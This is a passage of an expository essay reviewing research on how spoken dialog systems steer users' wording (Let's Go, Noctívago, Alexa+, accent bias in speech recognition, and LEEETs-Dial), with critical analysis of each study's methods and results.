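The first study relied on the recognizer's output to determine what callers had said, which was risky because the recognizer made so many mistakes. For their next experiment, described in *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, Stoyanchev and Stent (2009) transcribed calls by hand. They studied how people gave the time of their journey, because callers to Let's Go did this in several ways. In one month of calls from 2006, 43.5 percent of times included "a.m." or "p.m.", 31.1 percent were bare times such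 as "six thirty", 16 percent used "o'clock", and 4.6 percent used phrases such as "in the morning".

To see whether callers would copy a form, the researchers needed them to say a time, hear the system's version and then say a time again. Callers would normally just say yes if the system had recognized their time, so the researchers had it fake an error by confirming a different time that sounded similar. For example, someone who asked for a bus at four thirty might hear "Leaving at four thirteen p.m.?" and have to correct it.

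These callers were members of the public with real journeys to make. They had to spend extra time correcting a mistake that the researchers had caused on purpose, which raises an ethical question. But using real callers made the test realistic, because people who want to catch a bus have good reason to concentrate on the time rather than on how they phrase it.

The experiment produced about 2,000 calls. The researchers looked for those in which the recognizer had returned a time at least twice, and transcribed 50 for each form the system used. They left out callers who asked to leave "now", which was the most common answer. The table gives the share of callers' utterances that used the same form as the system:

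| Form the system used | Before hearing it | Next utterance | Whole rest of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "a.m." or "p.m." | 25% | 49% | 63% |
| Bare time | 52% | 58% | 50% |
| With "in the morning", "in the afternoon" or "in the evening" | 4% | 5% | 4% |

Callers' use of "a.m." and "p.m." increased greatly. The system's wording explains this better than a wish to be clearer after a mistake, because callers who heard bare times had to correct the same kind of mistake, and their use of "a.m." and "p.m." fell from 30 to 21 percent. The effect also lasted beyond the next reply, as it did in Brennan's experiments, although callers may have heard the form again when the system confirmed their corrected time.

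The longer phrases had almost no effect. Stoyanchev and Stent suggest that callers may have doubted the system would recognize these phrases or may have found them inefficient. This is an important limit for designers, because "in the afternoon" is ordinary English and easy to understand, yet people don't seem to want to say it to a bus information line when "p.m." will do.

Adding "a.m." or "p.m." makes clear whether "six thirty" means morning or evening. If the system can get callers to include them by using them itself, it may not have to ask. The study did not measure whether this saved any questions or made the times easier to recognize.

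In 33 cases, the system happened to use the form that the caller had already chosen, and the caller kept it in the next utterance 81.8 percent of the time. In the 48 cases where the system used a different form, callers kept their own 37.5 percent of the time, switched to the system's 29.1 percent of the time and used a third form in the rest. Stoyanchev and Stent concluded that people are more likely to adapt to a system that seems to adapt to them.

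That interpretation is hard to establish from these figures. When the system's form matches the caller's, a caller who keeps that form is also copying the system, so the 81.8 percent could come from ordinary priming. The researchers also did not assign which callers heard a matching form. Callers who started with a common way of giving the time were more likely to hear a match, and people may be more likely to stick with a common form whatever they hear.

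Whatever the cause, if a caller says the time in a form that the recognizer handles well, the system should repeat that form, since the caller will probably use it again. The recognizer can then give it a higher probability, much as Gustafson and colleagues had proposed for words in the system's questions. If the system uses a different form, its designers should expect fewer than a third of callers to adopt it at once and prepare for several other ways of saying the time.

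### Which words callers took up

Carnegie Mellon researchers Parent and Eskenazi (2010) then looked at vocabulary more broadly in *Lexical entrainment of real users in the let's go spoken dialog system*. They used linear regression to analyze a year of hand-transcribed calls and concluded that callers adapted their vocabulary to the system's.

Existing calls are imperfect evidence that callers adopted the system's words. Let's Go repeated callers' answers in its confirmations, so the two sides could share words even if callers copied nothing. Parent and Eskenazi therefore also changed some of the system's vocabulary and examined how the distribution of callers' words shifted. They considered the result strong evidence of entrainment. Because they chose when the system's words would change, a matching shift in callers' words is much harder to explain as the system repeating its callers' words.

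Bergqvist, Manuvinakurike and colleagues (2020), in *Nontrivial Lexical Convergence in a Geography-Themed Game*, report that callers in Parent and Eskenazi's study adopted words common in everyday speech more often than those that were "unnatural or harder". Zoltan-Ford's participants readily used "retrieve", but a caller at a bus stop has less time and less reason to adopt an odd word.

This narrows a designer's options for replacing a word that the recognizer often gets wrong. Callers may not say the word that sounds most distinct. Researchers later had software choose words by their error rates, but callers still had to be willing to say those words.

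Familiarity may not be the only reason people accept a word. Bergqvist and colleagues had 32 people describe the positions of countries on a map to what they thought was an automated partner. Some began with words such as "left" and "above", and the partner asked them follow-up questions using compass directions. Compass directions rose from 15 percent of their location terms to 53 percent while the partner was using them, and to 65 percent after it stopped. People who began with compass directions and heard "left" and "right" did not change significantly, even though the participants had reported relying more on left-and-right directions in daily life.

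Only ten people heard compass directions, and only seven heard the alternative. The researchers' explanation is that people adopt a term if it seems better suited to the task, and compass directions suit a map. On a bus line, the everyday word usually suits the task too, so the calls to Let's Go could fit either explanation.

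## Noctívago: choosing the system's words by their error rates

Callers to Pittsburgh's bus line adopted some of the system's words, but this improves recognition only if the recognizer makes fewer errors on the new words than on the old ones. José Lopes, a doctoral student in Lisbon, looked for a way to choose words on that basis with Isabel Trancoso of INESC-ID, a Portuguese research institute, and Maxine Eskenazi, one of the researchers behind Let's Go.

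The test system, Noctívago, gave the times of Lisbon's night buses. CMU Portugal (2014), the program that paid for Lopes's visits to Carnegie Mellon, reported that Noctívago was not yet open to the public. Its callers were therefore trying out the system and probably didn't need a bus.

### Replacing the words that cause errors

Lopes, Eskenazi and Trancoso (2011), in *Towards choosing better primes for spoken dialog systems*, proposed a loop with four steps:

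1. Measure how often the recognizer gets each prime wrong.
2. Take the primes with high error rates out of the system's prompts and put synonyms in their place.
3. Check whether callers adopt the synonyms and whether the recognizer handles them better.
4. Keep the synonyms that work, replace the ones that do not, and repeat.

One of the words they tracked was "next", as in "next bus", which can be "próximo" or "seguinte" in Portuguese. The table shows what share of the time callers used each Portuguese word before and after the prompts changed.

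| Word for "next" | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| "Próximo" | 83.8% | 4.8% |
| "Seguinte" | 16.2% | 95.2% |

That is a shift of 79 percentage points, compared with 32 to 38 points when Stoyanchev and Stent changed verb forms on the Pittsburgh line. Both Portuguese words are ordinary, so callers gave up little by switching. People testing a service may also listen to its prompts more closely than people at a bus stop.

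How much a replacement can help depends on how many callers adopt it. If a share *a* of callers use the new word and the rest keep the old one, the average error rate is:

E = a × e(new) + (1 − a) × e(old)

Suppose the recognizer gets "próximo" wrong 40 percent of the time and "seguinte" 30 percent. These error rates are invented, but the shares of callers' use for each word are real. Callers' near-complete switch to "seguinte" would cut the average error rate on the word for "next" from 38.4 to 30.5 percent, a drop of 7.9 points out of the 10 that separate the two words.

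### More answers, right and wrong

The overall results also improved from the first week to the second. The word error rate during calls fell from 58.3 to 52.3 percent, and the dialog success rate (the share of calls in which callers got the information they asked for) rose from 48.5 to 54.8 percent.

But when the researchers reran recognition on the recordings offline, the word error rates were 30.0 percent for the first week and 30.6 percent for the second. If the new words had been easier to recognize, the second week should have had a lower error rate here too. The offline rates were also far lower than the live ones for the same speech. Much of the live error must therefore have come from the conditions in which the recognizer ran, and those conditions may have improved between the two weeks. The offline setup could have hidden a benefit that existed in the live calls, but the offline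 results don't support the idea that the new words caused the improvement.

The size of the live improvement is another reason for doubt. Suppose the replaced words made up a fifth of everything callers said, which is a generous estimate, and callers switched as completely as they did with "next". To account for a six-point fall in the overall error rate, the new words would still have needed error rates about 38 percentage points lower than the old ones.

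The success rate needs a closer look as well, because the system also gave answers in more calls, 80.8 percent compared with 68.7 percent. Subtracting the successful calls from these totals leaves the calls in which the caller got a wrong answer:

| Outcome, per 100 calls | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer | 48.5 | 54.8 |
| Wrong answer | 20.2 | 26.0 |
| No answer | 31.3 | 19.2 |

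The system answered more often, but its answers were no more reliable. Of the 12.1 additional answers per 100 calls, 6.3 were acceptable and 5.8 were wrong. Among calls that produced an answer, the share with an acceptable one fell slightly, from 70.6 to 67.8 percent.

Whether callers were better off depends on how bad a wrong answer is. A wrong answer can be worse than none, because the caller may wait at night for a bus that isn't coming instead of looking at a timetable. If a wrong answer does as much harm as an acceptable one does good, the net benefit per 100 calls was 28.3 in the first week and 28.8 in the second, so callers were almost no better off.

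Practice could also explain part of the gain. Nineteen people called in both weeks, so they had already used the system by the second. Levow found that new users quickly dropped wording that a system could not accept, even when its prompts stayed the same. Alternating the two sets of prompts from one call to the next, as Knott and colleagues had suggested for call routers, would have controlled for practice.

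Chance is harder to rule out for the rise in the success rate than for the rise in calls with an answer. By a rough calculation, the increase from 48.5 to 54.8 percent in the success rate would be statistically significant by the usual threshold only if each week had at least about 480 calls, or more if the same people called repeatedly. The rise in calls with an answer would need only about 100 calls in each week.

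The trial is therefore good evidence that callers will switch between two common words when the prompts switch, but weak evidence that this helped the recognizer.

### Choosing words during the call

A week-to-week loop gives every caller the same words, including callers the recognizer already understood. In *Automated two-way entrainment to improve spoken dialog system performance*, Lopes, Eskenazi and Trancoso (2013) had the system choose its words during the conversation. The system first adapts to the caller, so if the caller says "próximo", it can say "próximo" too. If the caller's word leads to poorer performance, the system tries to establish a new conceptual pact by proposing another word.

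*Acoustic-Prosodic Entrainment in Human-Human and Human-Computer Dialogue* (Levitan, 2014) describes the rule behind these choices. The system gives each prime a weight. It raises the weight when the caller uses the prime, and lowers it when the caller does not adopt the prime or when recognition fails after its use.

In this example with made-up weights, a word gains one point when the caller says it. When the system says the word, the word loses one point if the caller uses the alternative and two if the system fails to recognize the reply. The system uses the word with the higher total in its next prompt.

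| What happens | "Próximo" | "Seguinte" | Next prompt uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call begins | 0 | 1 | "Seguinte" |
| Caller says "próximo", and the system understands | 1 | 0 | "Próximo" |
| System cannot recognize the next reply | −1 | 0 | "Seguinte" |
| Caller says "seguinte", and the system understands | −1 | 1 | "Seguinte" |

In the second row, the system replaces its own word with the caller's, and in the third it in effect asks the caller to try another. It never rejects a word outright, so a caller who keeps saying "próximo" may still be understood.

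However, recognition can fail for reasons unrelated to the word in the prompt. If a truck passes or the recognizer misses a street name in the caller's answer, the word still loses points. Such accidents even out over thousands of calls, but one call to a bus line contains only a few exchanges, so a system that relied on the current call alone could easily abandon a good word.

When the researchers tested the method in two systems, the estimated dialog error rate fell by 10 percent and the average number of turns by 6 percent. Both are relative reductions, so if half of all calls had failed before, 45 percent would fail afterward, and a 15-turn call would be about one turn shorter. Because the error rate was an estimate, it may not include every wrong answer, a failure that had become more common in the 2011 trial.

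Eskenazi told CMU Portugal that Lopes had put his method for choosing words on the live Let's Go line, "so he had real users testing it". Lopes gave two reasons for the better performance. The system could detect a word that was causing problems and propose a synonym, and it could detect which word a caller preferred and adopt it. Only the first changes how the caller speaks. The 10 percent reduction covers both, so it doesn't isolate the effect of steering callers. To separate them, the researchers could have compared a version that only adopted callers' words with one that only proposed synonyms.

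A method that proposes words in the middle of a call also depends on callers adopting them quickly. Ostrand and colleagues' experiment with office supplies is some evidence that they will. Students adopted the agent's names for items as often in the first third of the session as in the last. An average of seven other items came between seeing a name and having to type it, so students were not just repeating the last word on the screen. Telephone callers may find it harder to adopt the system's words.

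### From rules to a trained model

The 2013 rules were written by hand. Lopes, Eskenazi and Trancoso (2015), in *From rule-based to data-driven lexical entrainment models in spoken dialog systems*, trained a model to make the same decisions from features of each candidate word. A good candidate had to be easy for the recognizer to understand and normal in the context.

As before, the model learned to use the caller's words unless performance suffered, in which case it proposed different ones. In live tests, it lowered the word error rate and the share of callers' words that were outside the recognizer's vocabulary. It also increased the number of concepts (pieces of information the system needs, such as a stop or a time) that callers conveyed correctly.

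These measures resolve some of the doubts about the 2011 trial. A change in the live equipment can alter the word error rate even when callers say the same things, but if the vocabulary stays the same, the share of words outside it depends on the callers. A fall in that share suggests that callers were using more suitable words. The number of correct concepts is also closer to what callers care about than the word error rate.

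### Getting callers to stop shouting

Synonyms can't fix errors caused by the way a caller speaks, such as by shouting or over-articulating (pronouncing words too carefully). Fandrianto and Eskenazi tested three remedies for these habits and found that shouting hurt a system's performance more than over-articulation did.

Levitan explains how the remedies worked. Two classifiers, programs trained to sort speech into categories, listened for the two speaking styles. When one of them judged a style more than 55 percent likely, the system chose a response at random:

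| Response | To shouting | To over-articulation |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Asks the caller to speak more quietly | Asks the caller to speak normally |
| Implicit | Lowers the volume of its own voice | Speeds up its own voice |
| Backoff | Changes the subject | Changes the subject |

A system can change the subject because people may drop a habit when they move on to something new. For example, a system that has failed twice to get the destination might ask about the departure time and return to the destination later.

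The explicit request worked best against both shouting and over-articulation. A quieter voice came second against shouting and a change of subject third, but the two did about equally well against over-articulation.

Levitan nevertheless considered the implicit method more elegant, because callers do not notice it and it needs no extra turn for an instruction. It also does less harm when the classifier is wrong, which must happen fairly often with a threshold as low as 55 percent. A caller who is already speaking normally may be annoyed by a request to do so, but would hardly object to a slightly faster voice.

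Callers have no logical reason to assume that the volume a system uses is the volume it understands best. Levitan therefore took the success of the quieter voice as a sign that people match volume automatically. That is plausible, but Levitan had noted in a proposal the previous year that people often model the change they want, for example by raising their voices when they need the other person to speak up. Callers may have taken the quieter voice as such a hint and followed it on purpose.

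Levitan had planned a more detailed test in that 2013 proposal. The system would act only when the recognizer had low confidence in its result. It would then measure the volume, pitch and length of what the caller had said, and check whether any fell in a range that often led to errors. Measuring these directly would remove the need for a classifier and catch problems that do not amount to a recognizable style, such as a caller speaking at a somewhat too high pitch without shouting.

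The system would ask the caller to repeat in one of four ways. It could request a specific change in how the caller spoke, demonstrate the change in its own voice, do both by saying "Please speak more quietly" quietly, or simply ask again. Levitan included the last condition because some callers would correct themselves anyway. She wanted to know whether the next reply showed the change, whether the recognizer did better with it, and whether the caller later went back to the old habit.

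In the proposal, Levitan also considered how much the system should change its voice. In recordings of people playing computer games together, Levitan had found that speakers matched some features of a partner's voice more closely when those features were unusual, such as a very loud or very quiet voice. An exaggerated change might therefore influence callers more, but they would also be more likely to notice it, and if they did, the method would lose its main advantage. Levitan planned to start with a slight change and increase it until callers responded. The 2014 thesis still left the effect of exaggerated voices on users for future work.

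For the thesis, Levitan instead built a system that adapted to the user. A program measured the volume and speed of each thing a person said, and an animated adviser in a card game matched both in its reply. In an exploratory study, people preferred this adviser to one that did not match them and were more likely to ask for its advice.

If the system matches a loud caller's volume and the caller then matches the system's, both can get louder until they are shouting. Levitan prevented this by keeping the system's voice within a normal range, even when the caller's voice went beyond it.

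*Measuring and implementing lexical alignment* (Srivastava, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that make an agent use the same words as its user and treats them as a way to personalize the conversation. Such a system may be pleasant to talk to, but if it copies a word that its recognizer handles badly, it encourages the user to keep saying that word. Lopes's rule avoided this by adopting callers' words only while recognition was working well.

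### Which words people keep

Bergqvist and colleagues' map game, in which players who said "left" and "above" started using compass directions, also included a simpler swap. For 15 of the 32 players, the partner's questions used whichever of "borders" and "next to" the player had not been using. The table gives that phrase's share of the location terms the researchers counted.

| Phrase the partner used | Before | While the partner used it | After the partner stopped |
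|---|---|---|---|
| "Borders" (9 players) | 0% | 31% | 26% |
| "Next to" (6 players) | 1% | 28% | 5% |

Players copied both phrases about equally while hearing them, but afterward they kept using only "borders". The researchers argue that people usually describe neighboring countries as bordering each other, so players accepted "borders" as an improvement and dropped "next to" once they were no longer reminded of it. The groups were tiny, and the six players who heard "next to" used it only 15 times in that stage, so the comparison is only suggestive.

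A telephone service could work around this problem by repeating the less natural word in every prompt, since calls are short and the system speaks before each answer. But it could not expect callers to remember that word on their next call. They might remember a word that suited the task, which would make the next call easier.

The researchers had expected the switch to compass directions to be difficult, because it requires thinking about position differently, not just using a different label. Players switched anyway, and their descriptions did not become significantly less accurate. But players who heard "borders" or "next to" hardly changed their use of compass directions during the game, so the switch did not happen simply because later countries were easier to describe that way.

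But the researchers had chosen each player's phrases based on what that player said about the first four countries. Someone who happened to use few compass directions at the start would probably have used more later anyway, which would exaggerate the effect of the partner's questions. The same bias could have made the less suitable words look more successful than they were, yet the players who heard "left" and "right" still showed no significant change.

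A word with a higher error rate can be the better replacement if more callers are willing to use it. Suppose the recognizer gets a common word wrong 40 percent of the time, and a designer has two synonyms that could replace it. One is unusual, with an error rate of 10 percent, but only 30 percent of callers will say it. The other is ordinary, with an error rate of 20 percent, and 90 percent of callers will say it. The formula for the average error rate gives 31 percent with the unusual word and 22 percent with the ordinary one.

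## Voice assistants and who still has to adapt

The designer of a telephone service could put the words callers needed into the questions the system asked. With a home assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, the user speaks first and must already know what to say. In this respect, early assistants were more like Speech Graffiti than a telephone bus information line, except that their users had no tutorial.

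### Set phrases for lights and timers

In late 2025, Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* described the "almost-robotic" commands that the original Alexa had required. To switch on one lamp, the reviewer had to say "turn on the kitchen sink light" and could not call it "the light over the sink". He also had to give commands one at a time and repeat Alexa's name before each. His five-year-old son had more trouble, because his "ums", pauses and repeated words regularly confused the system.

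The recognizer could probably transcribe "the light over the sink," but the program that received the text had trouble matching it to a device and an action. By this time, the software that interpreted the recognizer's output limited what people could say more than the recognizer's vocabulary did.

Amazon publishes lists of requests to try, which serve much the same purpose as the example phrases in a call router's prompt. Each example shows people that a function exists and gives them wording that should work. With the original Alexa, users had to remember both. Someone who knew that Alexa could control the thermostat but forgot how to ask had to guess the wording.

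### What Amazon promised in 2025

On February 26, 2025, Amazon introduced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models. In its live coverage of the launch, Amazon (2025) promised conversations with "no precise 'Alexa' language". The Romanian technology site itmania.ro reported that Amazon had also admitted that people often needed "Alexa Speak", or carefully constructed commands, with earlier versions. In its main announcement, updated in July 2026, Amazon tells customers they can speak in "half-formed thoughts" and colloquial expressions.

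Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, also told a conference in December 2025 that users no longer had to pronounce everything perfectly (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon’s new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos*). This is a separate claim from accepting any wording, since a system can do that and still mishear an unfamiliar accent.

The promise about wording has some support. The Consumer Reports reviewer found that Alexa+ correctly identified the lamp he meant by "the light over the sink" and turned on the exhaust fan when he remarked that the bathroom was damp. It accepted several commands in one sentence and understood his son almost every time. This was one household's experience, but these kinds of requests had failed there before.

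David Pogue, a former New York Times technology columnist, got worse results in the summer of 2026. He tried 135 tasks for *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, and Alexa+ got about half of them right. Bergmann (2026) notes in *Alexa+ versagt im Test* that many of the tasks came from Amazon's list of suggestions. Most of the failures Pogue describes had nothing to do with how he phrased his requests. For example, Alexa+ played the wrong songs because it treated his paid Spotify account as a free one.

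In one case, though, Amazon did ask Pogue to change his wording. In its list, Amazon suggested telling Alexa that the pizza for cheese lovers was out of the oven, and promised that Alexa would pass the message on in a quirky way. When Pogue said this, Alexa+ answered, "Sounds delicious." Amazon's public relations staff told him to begin with "Announce that", but when he did, the device only played back a recording of his voice. Amazon maintained that most customers had a better experience and said it had begun fixing several of the bugs.

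Freer phrasing is also less useful to people who have already learned the commands. The German reviewer Martin Thalberg had used Alexa for years to switch lights, set timers and add to a shopping list. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he reports that he turned Alexa+ off after a week because Amazon had spoiled what used to work. A short, fixed command works well for setting a timer, so conversation offers a user like Thalberg little benefit, and he is worse off if the assistant becomes less reliable.

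### Who changes how they speak

The people who have to adapt most are often those whose English differs from that in a recognizer's training data. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 of them between 2023 and 2025. Most participants in Atlanta were African American, and most in Tucson were Native American. Participants on the Gulf Coast included African Americans and French Creole speakers, and those in Miami Beach were mainly Caribbean and Latino.

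Eighty-three percent of participants said they repeated themselves when a voice system failed to understand them. At the three sites where the questionnaire listed specific changes in speech, 73 percent said they spoke louder, 71 percent slowed down, 67 percent enunciated more and 60 percent changed their words. In Atlanta, where the questionnaire offered one broader option, 58 percent said they modified their speech or switched to another variety of English. About half of all participants said they stopped using the technology.

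Some of this effort is probably wasted. The Let's Go team in Pittsburgh found that its system understood callers less often when they shouted or pronounced words too carefully. Those callers were using a much older recognizer, but people evidently still respond to a machine's mistakes by speaking as they would to a person who is hard of hearing.

One Gulf Coast participant told Liang and Wassink, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Another described speaking slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, which worked but felt awkward. A participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A participant in Tucson said they always wondered what they had done wrong, though they knew the fault lay elsewhere.

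The survey had no comparison group of mainstream American English speakers, who also repeat themselves to machines, so the 83 percent alone does not establish an unequal burden. The researchers recruited through community groups, universities, flyers and advertisements, so the percentages may not hold for these communities as a whole. A 2023 study described in *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) provides better evidence of a difference. When a voice assistant made many errors, Black participants reported lower self-esteem and worse moods, while white participants did not.

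Three-quarters of the survey participants said they would provide recordings of their voices to improve the technology, and 63 percent said they would pay for a service that recognized them better.

### Error rates by group

Whether these speakers need to adapt depends on how often recognizers misunderstand them. In a 2020 test by Koenecke and colleagues, five commercial recognizers had roughly twice the word error rate for speakers of African American English as for white speakers, as recounted in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026). *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives more recent figures, comparing four companies' recognizers on speech from the Pacific Northwest.

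| Recognizer | White | African American | Chicano | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

White speakers had the lowest error rate with every recognizer, although African American speakers matched it with IBM's. The choice of recognizer mattered even more, since Amazon's made fewer errors for every group than any of the others made for white speakers. A company that switched to Amazon's could therefore spare many of its users from having to adapt, but the recognizer would still make nearly twice as many errors for Chicano speakers as for white speakers.

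The gap in error rates between accents has not consistently narrowed as recognizers have improved. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, most of which included people who spoke English as a second language. In each set, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English.

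The method tends to produce large gaps because it always uses the accent with the worst results. With 16 systems, the researchers could also have missed a modest decline, particularly as some developers had aimed to cover more languages rather than improve English. But the results are hard to reconcile with steady progress. From one system to the next, the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points, while systems stayed reliable for mainstream American English. One reason, Metzger and colleagues suggest, is that a developer could make a system worse for these speakers without noticing, since only 12 of the 61 tests that developers reported for these systems took any account of accent.

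Mojarad and Tang looked for the features of speech that cause the errors. They ran five recognition models on 10,036 utterances from interviews with African American speakers, and concentrated on one feature of pronunciation and one of grammar. The first is shortening a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes". The second is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Both are regular features of African American English, and many other English speakers also shorten these consonant groups.

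The missing verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance more than a shortened consonant group did, and the shortened group mostly affected the word that contained it. When both occurred, their effects added up without making each other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce either effect. To avoid these errors, a speaker would therefore have to change both grammar and pronunciation. This is a much larger request than telephone designers had made, since they had mostly asked callers to choose a different word.

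### When an assistant acts on a misheard word

Many current voice agents pass the recognizer's text to a language model, which selects an action and sends a command to another program. The model can sometimes recover the user's meaning despite a mistake in the text, but not if the mistaken version also makes sense. If a bank customer says "fifteen" and the recognizer returns "fifty", the model may prepare a transfer for the wrong amount.

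NatWest, a British bank, has studied this problem using spoken financial questions from people with various British accents. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) found that higher word error rates went with less accurate commands (a correlation of −0.93). They also warn that the error rate does not always reflect whether the assistant completes the task, presumably because some words matter much more than others.

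Speech-to-speech models, in which the language model works from the sound itself instead of a separate recognizer's transcript, may reduce the problem. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested both designs on 90 scenarios. Accented speech reduced task completion by an average of 10 percentage points in agents with a separate recognizer, and by 17 points in the worst-affected agent. None of the speech-to-speech models became significantly less accurate. When accents were combined with background noise, the average loss was 19 points for agents with a separate recognizer and no more than 5 for speech-to-speech models.

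These results are encouraging for people with accents, although 90 scenarios may be too few to reveal a loss of a few points. Some agents with separate recognizers also handled accents well. If speech-to-speech models keep their advantage outside the laboratory, redesigning an agent could help these users more than any advice on how to speak.

### Whether people copy an agent that understands them

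People may go on adapting to machines out of habit. In the office-supplies experiment by Ostrand and colleagues, students often adopted the agent's unusual names for things even when it accepted the ordinary ones. The agent first ordered eight items by name, and the student picked each from a set of four pictures. The student then had to order the same items from the agent. The agent always accepted the popular name, such as "couch", in one group, always rejected it in another, and accepted it at random half the time in a third.

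This third group used the agent's names 72.2 percent of the time, between the other two groups' rates and not significantly different from either. Feedback could influence only students who had not already copied the agent, because those who said "sofa" from the start never found out whether "couch" would have worked. When the agent accepted both names, 33.5 percent of students' answers used a different name from the agent's. Consistent rejection reduced that share by about three-tenths, to 23.6 percent.

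Ostrand and colleagues suggest that students arrived expecting a conversational agent to understand little, perhaps from experience with earlier ones, and copied it to be safe. They doubt that priming alone can explain the result, because priming would have affected all three groups equally. But the experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether students would also have copied a human colleague who had just read them the names of items in a company catalog.

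Blevins did compare people's conversations with ChatGPT and with each other, and found similar rates of copying for nouns and for small grammatical words, such as articles and pronouns. Users were on average 3.5 percentage points more likely than usual to use a given type of word right after ChatGPT used it. In conversations between people, the increase was 2 to 3.6 points. Users did not consistently copy ChatGPT more or less as a conversation went on.

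Blevins's explanation is that people adapt to a machine much as they would to a person once its language is fluent enough. In a 2021 study, Bhatt and Rios found that people adapted differently to bots than to people, but those bots often gave incoherent replies. If Blevins is right, designers can still expect people to copy a fluent system, but no more than they would copy a person.

These conversations were typed, so ChatGPT did not have to recognize accents. In the survey by Liang and Wassink, 27 percent of participants said they imitated the voice assistant when it failed to understand them, and in Miami Beach the figure was 47 percent. An average over all users could therefore hide a group that still has to imitate machines to be understood.

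### Training the system to use the user's words

A designer can instead have the system adopt the user's words. Kumar and Dušek (2024) tried this in *LEEETs-Dial* with a text system for tasks such as booking hotels and finding trains. When a user asked for "a reservation", the original system might answer that "the booking" had failed. They wanted it to say "reservation" too.

The system used GPT-2, an early language model. It first wrote a summary of what the user wanted, looked this up in a database and then composed a reply. Kumar and Dušek changed only the last step, and compared three ways of training it on about 10,000 typed conversations between people:

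- **Weighting the examples.** If more than 25 percent of the words in a human reply also appeared in the user's message, that reply counted ten times as much in training.
- **Adding a penalty.** Training normally penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the correct next word. Kumar and Dušek added a second penalty, −α log Σ p(u), where p(u) is the probability that the model gives to a word u from the user's message. The penalty falls as the total probability of the user's words rises, and α controls how much it counts.
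- **Supplying keywords.** The model received a list of the user's words to reuse. During training, these were mainly words that the human reply had actually repeated. In use, the program chose words that the model's internal scores marked as important.

People then ranked seven systems' replies to 100 messages by how natural they sounded, with 1 as the best rank. The table gives results for the original and four of the new versions.

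| Version | Words in replies that the user had used | Task success | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.7% | 65.8% | 4.18 |
| Weighted examples | 22.9% | 68.6% | 3.16 |
| Penalty, α = 0.2 | 23.7% | 65.3% | 4.17 |
| Penalty, α = 0.5 | 29.6% | 45.7% | Not ranked |
| Keywords | 25.8% | 66.3% | 3.25 |

Weighting the examples and supplying keywords made replies sound more natural without reducing task success. The small gains in success were within the variation between training runs. With a strong penalty, the system copied so much that it got worse at its task, and some versions just repeated phrases from the user's message. An older method that chose among replies by their overlap with the user's words reached 31.9 percent, but people ranked its short, abrupt replies last.

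More recent models adapt to a user's wording more readily. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (Schaaij et al., 2025) describes a travel-planning experiment in which researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to match or avoid the user's wording. The instructions made a significant difference, though a hidden person corrected some of the model's output. Even without such instructions, ChatGPT in Blevins's study copied its users far more than they copied it, and the imbalance held in all eight languages tested.

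A system that copies its user's wording spares the user from learning the system's vocabulary, but it must first recognize the user's words correctly. If the recognizer turns "couch" into "coach", the system will say "coach" too. Kumar and Dušek worked with typed messages and scored each reply separately, so their results don't show whether users would adapt less over a whole spoken conversation.

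### What steering is still for

Telephone systems steered callers mainly because a recognizer could not return a word outside its grammar or vocabulary. That limit no longer affects most everyday requests to an assistant like Alexa+. A version of the problem remains for people whose accents recognizers handle badly, because the system may not recognize how they pronounce words that are in its vocabulary. Suggesting another phrase helps only if the new phrase happens to be easier to recognize in that accent.

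Better recognition also can't resolve an ambiguous request. Someone who asks for "Hello" may want the song by Adele or the one by Lionel Richie. Amazon tells users in *Conversations with Alexa+* that they need to correct such a mistake only once, because Alexa will remember which song they meant. The user still has to make that correction, but the system adapts afterward.

Users also need to know what an assistant can do, and free phrasing may make this harder to discover. A menu lists the available services, but an assistant that invites any request doesn't show users its limits. Amazon still offers examples of things to try with Alexa+, which are useful even if users don't have to copy them word for word, but the examples need to work. When Pogue asked for a playlist of Broadway opening numbers, Alexa+ said it had made one and played other songs. The feature was available only with Amazon's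 own music service, and telling him that would have helped him more than any suggested wording.

Voice agents would still fail at some tasks even if they recognized every word and users phrased every request perfectly. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports that voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31 to 51 percent of a set of customer-service-style tasks with clean audio and no interruptions. The language model GPT-5 completed 85 percent when it worked in text and could take time to reason. With realistic noise, accents and interruptions, the voice agents completed 26 to 38 percent. Most of the gap between the voice agents and GPT-5 was therefore present even with clean audio, where the need to reason while keeping up a conversation probably mattered more than how the user spoke.

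Old telephone methods could still help where only a few answers make sense. When Pogue tried to book a plumber, Alexa+ asked when he needed one and displayed four choices, including "ASAP". He said "ASAP", and it replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." Pogue asked why Amazon had not made it listen only for the four answers on the screen. A narrow grammar would have done that. It might help most where an accent makes one word sound like another, because the recognizer would have only a few answers to tell apart.

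## Whether steering a caller's words is manipulation

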